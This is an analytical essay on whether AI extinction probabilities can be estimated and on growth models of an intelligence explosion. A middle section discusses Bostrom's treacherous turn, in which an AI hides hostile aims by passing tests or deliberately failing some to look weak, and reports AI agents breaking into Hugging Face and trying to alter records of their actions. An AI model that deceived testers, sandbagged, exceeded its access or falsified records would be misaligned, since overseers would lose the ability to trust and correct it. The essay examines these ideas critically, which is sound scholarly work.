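Reference classes are never perfect, but some are much better than others. If an insurer switched from one set of past drivers to another, its estimates of accident risk might differ by 20 percent, which is close enough to set a premium. Political events are harder. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied forecasters for twenty years, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, yet a forecaster could group it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this method for Greece, but they think extinction by AI is far more unlike anything on record. The most important questions are whether people can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and past accidents provide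 no evidence about either.

Forecasters have some evidence to use, since the record of past inventions is at least some reason to doubt a forecast of 99 percent. But Freitas-Groff's results mostly support the view that no estimate is reliable enough to use, since the highest estimate was more than 1,600 times the lowest, too wide a range for an insurer to set a premium.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know roughly how the frequency falls as the energy rises. Suppose impacts of a certain size come every ten years, and each tenfold rise in energy makes them ten times rarer. An impact a million times as energetic then comes about once in ten million years. Physics and data from nuclear weapons tests give the energy at which an impact would raise enough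 dust to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. Combining this energy with the impact frequencies gives a probability for an event that nobody has observed.

For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people will govern it, and no known law connects small cases to large ones. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming it will need as much as the human brain, then estimating how much the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions much shakier than the ones about asteroids. Even if the assumptions about the brain were right, they would only help predict when human-level AI will arrive, and the chance of losing control of it would still be unknown.

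Only the multiplication in Carlsmith's six-step estimate is deductive, although the steps together look like a deduction. He had to judge each of the six probabilities, so his total is as subjective as they are.

### Guesses and the guesses behind them

Estimates must then rest on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the most careful forecasting tournament on the subject, held in 2022, high estimates from AI experts were at least a hundred times as large as low estimates from superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The forecasters' written explanations troubled Narayanan and Kapoor more than this spread did. Some forecasters imagined AI talking the operators of critical systems into handing over control. Others imagined it cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold,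 or finding its resources in space and leaving Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think the forecasters' hunches deserve more trust than anyone else's.

Even a good model would leave some guesswork, because its users would have to allow for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a million. Its users guess that there is a 1 percent chance that the model is badly wrong, and that the risk would be 10 percent if it were. The total risk is then about 0.1 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the two guesses rather than from the model.

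Alexander defended percentages partly by arguing that everyone reads them the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a good counterexample in Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They would want a number about a thousand times lower before they used that term. They think experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

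### How many forecasts would expose a bad forecaster

Alexander also defended the estimates by citing the track record of well-calibrated forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a forecaster's skill at predicting elections would not make anyone believe their predictions about aliens. They add that even within a familiar subject, a track record is very little evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events.

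They show this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, but never gives a number below 1 percent. If the true probability is one in a million, G still says 1 percent, which is ten thousand times too high.

The logarithmic score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened, and higher scores are better. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1 percent, and forecaster F gives it 0.1 percent while forecaster G gives it 1 percent. F scores better by 0.009 if the event doesn't happen and worse by 2.3 if it does. Over a thousand such questions, F should gain about 9 points from the events that don't happen and lose 2.3 on the one that does, but a few more events than expected would hide this advantage. F's advantage is even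 smaller under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95 percent chance that forecaster F outscores forecaster G. Both figures are orders of magnitude that omit constant factors. They also assume that F and G answer different questions. Most of the noise then comes from the questions themselves, because the forecaster who happens to get more questions with nearly even odds will score worse.

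If both answer the same questions, this noise disappears. F and G give identical answers to 99 percent of them, and those scores cancel exactly. Under the logarithmic score, F's average lead is about 0.000025 per question, and the standard deviation of the lead is about 0.005. After *N* questions, F should be ahead by 0.000025 × *N*, while luck typically moves the total by 0.005 × √*N*. A 95 percent chance of being ahead requires the lead to be 1.645 times the typical luck, which gives:

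*N* = (1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000

The luck is lopsided, because F's losses are rare and large, and allowing for this raises the answer to about 140,000.

| Scoring rule | Different questions, published figure | Different questions, constants included | Same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 million | 2 billion | 140,000 |
| Brier | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 100,000 |

The published figures greatly exaggerate the difficulty, but 140,000 questions are still far too many for any person to answer. Only about 1,400 of them would concern events with a true probability below 1 percent, and the comparison between F and G would depend on the seven or so of those events that happened.

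A better-designed test, with every question about a rare event, would need only 1,400 questions. Detecting gross exaggeration would take even fewer. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because the chance of that result would be only 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent, if they were accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they write that systematic overestimation of tail risks, meaning very unlikely disasters, is "simply empirically undetectable".

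The number of questions also matters less than it did in 2024. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and that a machine can answer 140,000 of them. But he adds that researchers still have to learn how accuracy declines on less ordinary questions. A machine with an excellent record of forecasting rare bankruptcies and storms might be no better than others at forecasting extinction. The lack of a reference class is therefore the serious part of the argument, and the large number of questions adds less to it than it seems to.

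Forecasts about the end of the world also take too long to check, so researchers have tried paying forecasters according to how well they predict one another's answers. This method gave good results on the effects of Covid-19 policies. Where evidence is scarce, however, Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to reward people for staying close to figures already published.

### Reasons to suspect the numbers are too high

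Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who already worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. In most fields, results would soon reveal a shared bias like this, just as a few elections would reveal that some forecasters always favoured the incumbent.

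Critics also blame the logarithmic scoring rule for pushing estimates up. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1 percent to something that never happens is penalized very little. An unsure forecaster therefore does best to report a number toward the high end of the plausible range.

That isn't necessarily an error. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is probably one in a million, but sees a 40 percent chance that it is 1 percent. The logarithmic score rewards reporting the average, about 0.4 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median, here one in a million, may be closer to what people mean by a "true belief". But expected losses depend on the average, as they did for the sixteen planets, so a decision maker needs the number that the score rewards.

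### Predicting a smarter mind

These objections concern missing evidence that might one day be found. If the strong form of Vinge's event horizon is right, the problem is permanent. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI safety that Yudkowsky largely wrote, accepts that individual actions, such as the exact moves of a superhuman chess program, cannot be predicted.

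Yudkowsky replies that people can often predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines watching Garry Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to guess Kasparov's next move can only pick the one that looks best, and would pick the same move for Mr. G in the same position. Believing that Kasparov is the better player doesn't help with guessing his moves, but it is a very good reason to expect him to win. A spectator who understands none of the moves can still get the odds from the players' Elo ratings. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the general claim that as a program gets more capable, observers become less sure of its actions and more sure of the outcome.

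Some physical systems behave in a similar way. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce, so after twelve bounces an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks the ball bounces off. No forecaster, however intelligent, could predict the ball's path beyond that point, although it is easy to predict that the ball will end up at the bottom of the machine.

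The chess example refutes the claim that smarter minds are unpredictable in principle. It is less helpful for putting a number on AI risk. The spectator knows that Kasparov wants to win, whereas the aims of a future superintelligence are one of the main things in dispute. If it got whatever it wanted, human survival would depend on those aims. The spectator's odds also come from the results of thousands of earlier games, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that this kind of record is missing for AI risk.

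The horizon argument doesn't support optimists either. If nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, they can't predict that it would be harmless.

### When good behaviour proves nothing

A probability should change when new evidence comes in. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the philosopher John Danaher (2015) says that one well-known argument about AI risk comes close to ruling this out. He compares it with an argument that some believers use to defend God.

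The believers are answering the problem of evil. Critics of religion point to suffering such as that of a deer that burns in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. They argue that because this suffering seems pointless, it probably is, and a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems" to "is", saying that human minds are small and God may have reasons beyond our understanding.

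Bostrom's *Superintelligence* rejects a similar inference, from an AI's good behaviour in tests to its safety. An obvious safety check is to keep an AI in a closed environment, test it many times, and release it only if it always behaves well. Bostrom argued that a hostile AI of sufficient intelligence would behave well until people could no longer stop it, which he called the treacherous turn. It might deliberately fail some tests to look weak, or even let its programmers shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals. If so, good behaviour does not prove good intentions, just as apparently pointless suffering does not prove God's absence.

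Sceptical theism has awkward consequences. If any suffering may serve a hidden good, we can't be sure we should help an injured child we find tied to a tree, though we obviously should. Danaher thinks the idea of a treacherous turn also has awkward consequences, though only for how we treat AI. If an AI can hide its intelligence, a dangerous one may already exist. In 2015, he suggested Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson as candidates.

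Danaher saw two ways to respond. One is to reject the consequence as absurd and give up the idea that produced it. People can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow from the fact that it always has, but they sensibly plan on it, and perhaps they should trust a long record of safe AI in the same way. The other is to accept the consequence, in which case even Bostrom wasn't worried enough, and people should stop all AI research and hope it is not too late. Danaher did not choose between them. He wanted both sides to settle how likely a scenario has to be, beyond merely possible, before it counts as a reason.

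Suppose forecasters initially give a new AI a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and a safe AI would pass every test. If a dangerous AI had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each test, ten passes in a row would lower the probability that the AI is dangerous to 8 percent, and fifty would lower it to about 0.1 percent. If a dangerous AI would always pass, the probability would still be 20 percent after a million tests, because it would only reflect the forecasters' starting opinion, which no test could correct.

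The treacherous turn makes estimates useless only if the deception is perfect, and events since 2015 suggest that it need not be. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to alter the records of what they had done, but people found out. Danaher's charge of absurdity is harder to sustain now that AI systems do try to hide things, but tests and investigations can still catch them, at least at their present level of ability.

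### The dispute over p(doom) in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. After the uproar that followed, Harford (2026) asked in *The problem with P(doom)* what such a number is for. He noted that Geoffrey Hinton had recently called 10 percent "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

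Harford, an economist and newspaper columnist, pointed out that Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them state a measurable outcome and a deadline, then waiting for the result. That method does not work for a forecast that everyone will die. Harford was more interested in a new project that Tetlock has joined, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest disaster by 2050 below 5 percent. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters against events, which might reveal something about the larger risks.

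This resembles the method for asteroids, but large and small asteroids obey the same physics, while an AI that kills a thousand people because of a software fault may have little in common with one that seizes power. A good record on the first kind of disaster therefore might not carry over to the second.

Harford complains more broadly that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy. Predictions make good small talk and attract attention. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, built a reputation by advertising the forecasts that came true. Harford also retells a story about an astrologer whom King Louis XI of France planned to execute. The king first asked him when he expected to die, and the astrologer saved his own life by answering that he would die three days before the king.

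Even an accurate forecast may not help. A mainframe maker once carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but didn't seriously consider whether that power would go into mainframes or into laptops and games consoles. Harford says the company should have thrown away its graphs and hired a science-fiction writer. By the same reasoning, a government with a correct p(doom) would still not know whether to fear a runaway AI or an engineered virus. Though incomplete, the company's forecast still had value, since a chip maker could have used it well.

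Shendruk (2026) was blunter in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Her article also unintentionally shows how easily such a number can be repeated without its conditions. She quoted Hubinger correctly but then restated his forecast as a chance of extinction by 2030, although a 10 percent risk spread evenly over ten years would be only about 4 percent by then. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that the public takes a safety researcher's "10 percent" as an expert measurement. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks, but nobody has anything comparable for extinction by AI. Gold thinks researchers should explain how things could go wrong without giving a number.

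The psychologist Steven Pinker took a similar view in November, in an exchange with Scott Alexander. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Pinker called such figures "moods with decimal points", as quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026).

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argued that the hazard is poorly defined. A risk calculation needs a specific hazard, but people name this one only as "AI", which covers everything from a chess program to a superintelligence. The demand for precision is fair, and people can meet it by saying which systems they mean and what those systems would do, but that would not supply the missing evidence.

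Several people who take the danger very seriously also dislike p(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he compares the number to an astrological sign. He complains that people with the same number may have completely different expectations of what will happen, and that most of them have no training in calibration. He also wants probabilities that depend on what people do. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if companies race and 2 percent if governments impose strict limits, and the two courses are equally likely. The overall p(doom) is 16 percent, but a minister deciding whether to impose limits needs the two separate figures.

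A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasted AI with asteroids. The chance that an asteroid hits Earth if nobody does anything is well defined. The reader argued that it is hard to say what "doing nothing" would mean for AI, because AI is dangerous only if people build it, and the same people work on making it controllable since customers want that. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here. A milder conclusion is that anyone who gives a probability should state the policy it assumes.

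### Unreliable does not mean low

Rejecting an estimate of 10 percent because it has no basis does not show that the risk is 1 percent, or zero. Prassas (2026), in *AI Doom Is Radically Uncertain*, doubts that such percentages mean anything, and cites a 1937 essay in which the economist John Maynard Keynes listed matters on which nobody could calculate a probability. "We simply do not know," Keynes wrote. His list included the price of copper twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the prospect of a European war, which broke out two years later. Keynes may well have been right that nobody could calculate the probability of war, but a government that ignored the danger for that reason would have made a terrible mistake.

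Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that the risk is zero, and they want governments to adopt policies that would help across a range of possible risks. But they also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. "Likely to increase" is a judgement of probability about an event with no precedent. They promised to defend it in a later essay, but by the standards of this one it needs a reference class or a theory as much as Hubinger's 10 percent does. Another reader asked whether uncertainty also counts against their own position, and added that if policies should be worth having when the risk is negligible, they should also be worth having when it is high.

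They explain in a footnote that they examine the reasons why forecasts might be too high, and set aside the reasons why they might be too low, because the people citing high numbers are the ones who want to restrict freedom, and so bear the burden of proof. This is a respectable political principle about who has to produce evidence, but it is not evidence about the size of the risk. Other fields use the opposite rule. A drug company, for example, must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Which rule suits AI depends partly on how bad the harm could be and whether anyone could undo it.

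Officials who decline to act also rely on some belief about the risk, as the government in the earlier example did when it turned down a $1 billion programme. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that officials need no forecast to refuse to act on evidence that nobody can justify to the public. This reply justifies refusing to ban AI better than it justifies refusing to spend $1 billion on research, because the research limits people's freedom only through a small tax.

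Gowers shares most of these doubts about estimates but still takes the danger seriously. He says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position on extinction by AI. He joined the new safety institute's advisory panel because the stakes were high and he didn't know how worried to be.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their objection as empirical, so better evidence or a sound theory could in principle answer it, though they "aren't holding [their] breath". The nearest thing to such a theory for an intelligence explosion is a mathematical model of how AI research would speed up.

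## Whether models of growth can show that an explosion is coming

Economists have equations for how research gets harder as knowledge grows, and several researchers have adapted them to AI. When AI systems do the research, growth in these equations can either fade or keep speeding up, depending on a few numbers that people can try to measure.

### The standard equation

In the standard model, AI capability, written A, grows at a rate that depends only on its current level:

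dA/dt = kA<sup>s</sup>

The constant k sets the initial speed of growth, and the exponent s determines how the percentage growth rate changes as A rises. If s is exactly 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If s is below 1, the rate falls. If s is above 1, the rate rises and A reaches a mathematical singularity.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.7 a year, so that capability starts out doubling about once a year.

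| s | A after 1 year | A after 4 years | A after 7.14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.97 | 11.8 | 58 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 16.4 | 148 |
| 1.1 | 2.07 | 26.7 | 1,024 |
| 1.2 | 2.13 | 60.6 | infinite |

After one year, the highest value is only 8 percent above the lowest, a gap that rough measures of AI capability could easily miss. With s at 1.1, the singularity comes after 14.3 years.

The model descends from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general:

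dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by 29 percent unless more researchers join. In Jones's account, technology kept growing exponentially because a growing population supplied more researchers.

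When AI systems do the research, better software adds to the research labour. Ord explains that A can stand for how efficiently AI systems use computing power. If computing power, C, is fixed, the amount of AI labour is C × A. Substituting this for L turns Jones's equation into the standard model, with s = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, s is 1.1. The extra labour then slightly outweighs the extra difficulty, and each doubling of A raises the percentage growth rate by 7 percent.

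Papers on this subject use "r" for two different numbers. Ord uses it for the exponent, called s here. Most others use it for the ratio λ/β, the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both have a threshold of 1, but their values can differ. In the example just given, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1, so using the ratio as the exponent would give a time to infinity of 7.1 years instead of 14.3.

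Ord also points out that if A is efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with more and more copies of equally clever researchers. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### What the returns have been so far

A March 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrates the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months, 4.5 months and so on, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both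 cases, but the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed only in the second.

Analysts estimate the real returns by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson rely most on an analysis of image recognition by the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of effort, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

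Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Techniques applied after the main training run might double the returns, and new abilities, rather than more efficient versions of old ones, might double them again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because past gains came while researchers' computing power was growing rapidly, whereas it would stay fixed in an explosion driven by software alone. The evidence therefore slightly favours acceleration, but each of these adjustments is large enough to move an estimate across the threshold.

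Crossing the threshold also matters less in the first year than the words "explosion" and "fizzle" suggest. If the returns were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, each later doubling would take 35 percent longer than the one before, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### Turning ranges into probabilities

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) built a simulation on these estimates. In their scenario, a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and its computing power then stays constant. They chose a range for each of four inputs, drew values at random from those ranges, and counted how often the model produced each outcome.

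| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Progress left before software reaches its limits, in years at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of progress from doubling the number of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In about 60 percent of the draws, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20 percent, at least ten years did. Davidson and Houlden thought that thirty years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works.

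The median of 1.2 for the returns comes from a long series of judgements. The starting point was 1.4, the figure for image recognition, which was doubled because more efficient training also makes models more capable. It was raised to 4 to account for techniques applied after training, then cut to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer grow. It was cut again, to 1.7, because researchers would no longer have ever-larger machines for which nobody had yet designed algorithms. Finally, 0.5 was subtracted because the easiest gains were expected to be gone by 2030.

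They then allowed the value to be up to three times higher or lower. The model's chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump follows from this choice, since 58 percent of the range, on a logarithmic scale, lies above 1. The chance would have been 74 percent if they had stopped the chain of adjustments at 1.7, and about 40 percent if they had used the chess estimate without adjustments.

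With every input at its median, the model also produces little acceleration. Software first doubles in about 11 days, and each doubling is slightly quicker than the last until the ninth, which takes about 10 days. Progress then slows as software approaches its limits. The pace never rises more than about 17 percent above its starting level. Software still doubles about 26 times in the first year, which Davidson and Houlden would count as a little over three years of overall AI progress, but almost all of this comes from the eightfold jump in pace on the first day. They based that jump partly on a survey of five researchers, whose guesses for the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times.

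The limits of software are even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden asked people how far learning could improve on the human brain and added up the guesses. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the forum LessWrong, one of the two later agreed that the uncertainty was "way bigger" than the simulation allowed. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

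Other simulations start earlier and use different assumptions about what drives progress. Davidson's previous one, for Open Philanthropy, gave a median of three years for AI to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to all of them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) centers on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Its results range from superintelligence within months of the first superhuman AI researcher to an explosion that stalls until the company gets more computing power.

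Using the model he helped build, Eli Lifland estimated a 26 percent chance that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43 percent chance within three. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip-making and the wider economy. The model's builders now expect full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model implied. This change came more from their improvements to the model than from new data.

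### Whether experiments would be a bottleneck

Testing an idea in AI takes computing power, so a fixed stock of chips could limit progress however many AI researchers there are. How much it would do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by a million, the chips stay the same, and the two inputs carry equal weight. Total research effort then rises about 250,000-fold if the elasticity is 2, and a thousandfold if it is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, research effort never quite doubles, even if more labour is added.

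Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying far more of it per employee, the two are good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58.

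But the best models also grew, so an experiment at nearly their scale became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. If the elasticity is below 1, a software-only explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

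The data are too limited to show which version is right. They consist of 27 observations, one per company per year, and include no direct figures for research computing. Whitfill and Wu instead used a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so the data contain no information about how companies trade experiments against researchers. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first version's result also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. When they calculated it another way, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

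Davidson and Houlden assumed an elasticity of exactly 1, at which scarce computing power slows research but never caps it. Eth and Davidson give some reasons why researchers could work around a shortage. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from experiments that used less than a thousandth as much computing power. The first version of the elasticity is closer to the truth if small experiments are usually this informative, and the second is closer if important ideas often work at small scale but fail at large scale.

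### Two conditions instead of one

The standard model assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and splits software progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

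An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people delay all the others. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. Efficiency and capability each have their own returns to research, and both returns must be above 1.

Tadepalli combined four estimates and concluded that AI needs about 2.5 times less computing power each year for the same performance. Research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Returns compare doublings of efficiency with doublings of staff, so we divide the logarithms of the two growth factors, which gives 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07.

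Capability is harder to estimate, because no one has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli inferred the trend from METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and software accounts for about 46 percent of the growth. Based on the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. This gives returns of 3.45, well above 1.

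Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges that spanned the published evidence.

| Returns above 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both efficiency and capability (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli says that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect disagreement among sources and come from a period when people still did most of the research. The more useful result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the draws. The outcome depends most on how fast efficiency improves. None of the draws in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

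Unfortunately, it is also the input on which estimates differ most. One of the four estimates comes from researchers who retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. They found that most of the efficiency gains since 2012 appear only in larger models, which leaves progress of about 9 percent a year that doesn't depend on scale. If that figure were right, the returns would be about 0.1, which would rule out an explosion.

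The model leaves out the computing power used in experiments, so it can't represent the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied, and this makes an explosion look more likely. It also makes an explosion look less likely by counting AI with better research taste than any human as merely more efficient. In the AI Futures simulation, such taste is the main cause of an explosion.

The central estimates of returns that Tadepalli collects from other work lie on both sides of 1.

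| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

All the models so far assume that progress depends on a fixed power of capability, at least until software nears its limits. Under that assumption, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord's paper, published in August 2026, shows that this result is specific to the chosen equation.

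Suppose capability grows at any rate f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA / f(A), and adding up these times gives the total time needed to get from the starting level to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

If the total is finite, there is a singularity at t*. The total is exactly 1 if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, but it is infinite if f(A) = A log A, even though A still grows much faster than exponentially. Starting from 10, A reaches 523 after one unit of time, about 24 million after two and more than 10<sup>20</sup> after three. Kurzweil preferred this kind of curve because it stays finite at every date. Such growth could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one works slightly better with more colleagues to learn from.

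Only a narrow set of equations produces growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity, so on its own this would be a minor exception. Ord's second argument makes such growth the normal case. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but real feedback happens in steps, each as long as one trip around the loop. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl gets louder about every tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to travel between them. In AI research, a step could last months, because a better system has to exist before it can help build the next one.

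A model with steps of fixed length can't produce a singularity, however large the gains, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity. Suppose capability, A, starts at 1, and each step takes six months and adds A² to A. Capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million after two and a half years. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after six months, when the version with steps has only reached 2.

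### Generation time

Ord calls the length of a step the generation time. A singularity requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985, eleven years before Yudkowsky made the same argument. In his example, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years.

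Generation times that approach zero too slowly do not produce a singularity. If they are 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ of a year, ¼ of a year and so on, their sum grows without limit, and the first ten years contain more than 12,000 generations. Ord proves that, for progress in steps, there is a singularity exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an unlimited sum. The gains can shrink, but no gain is large enough to make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

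Under this rule, the presence of a singularity is a poor guide to how dangerous the next few decades would be. If the generation times are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and each generation multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>, then A grows from 1 to a 620-digit number in about two years, yet there is never a singularity. If the generation times instead shrink slightly faster, as 1/n<sup>1.01</sup>, and the nth generation adds only 1/n to A, there is a singularity after about 101 years, but A gains only about 69 units in the first fifty years.

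Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to almost nothing. An AI system can already rewrite its instructions and tools in seconds, but these improvements soon run out if the model itself doesn't change. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that make the most advanced chips takes decades. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improvement, adds that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one shorter, and that the growing resources needed to check the results could hold progress back.

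Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about speed, and suggest that a company could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut a two-month training run to three weeks and still leave a tenfold gain for building a stronger system. If each run were shorter than the last, they argue, training could eventually take almost no time. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, and the results barely changed. But that version assumes the halving can continue as long as necessary, which Ord disputes. His doubt matters a great deal to whether a singularity could happen, but much less to whether three years of progress could happen in one year.

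If there is a minimum generation time, Ord expects an explosion to go through phases. At first, progress is exponential at the speed of human research. Growth then becomes faster than exponential as AI takes over the research and generations get shorter. Once they can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again at machine speed, then levels off as capability nears its ceiling. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, which would show when the second phase had begun and how much faster growth could still get.

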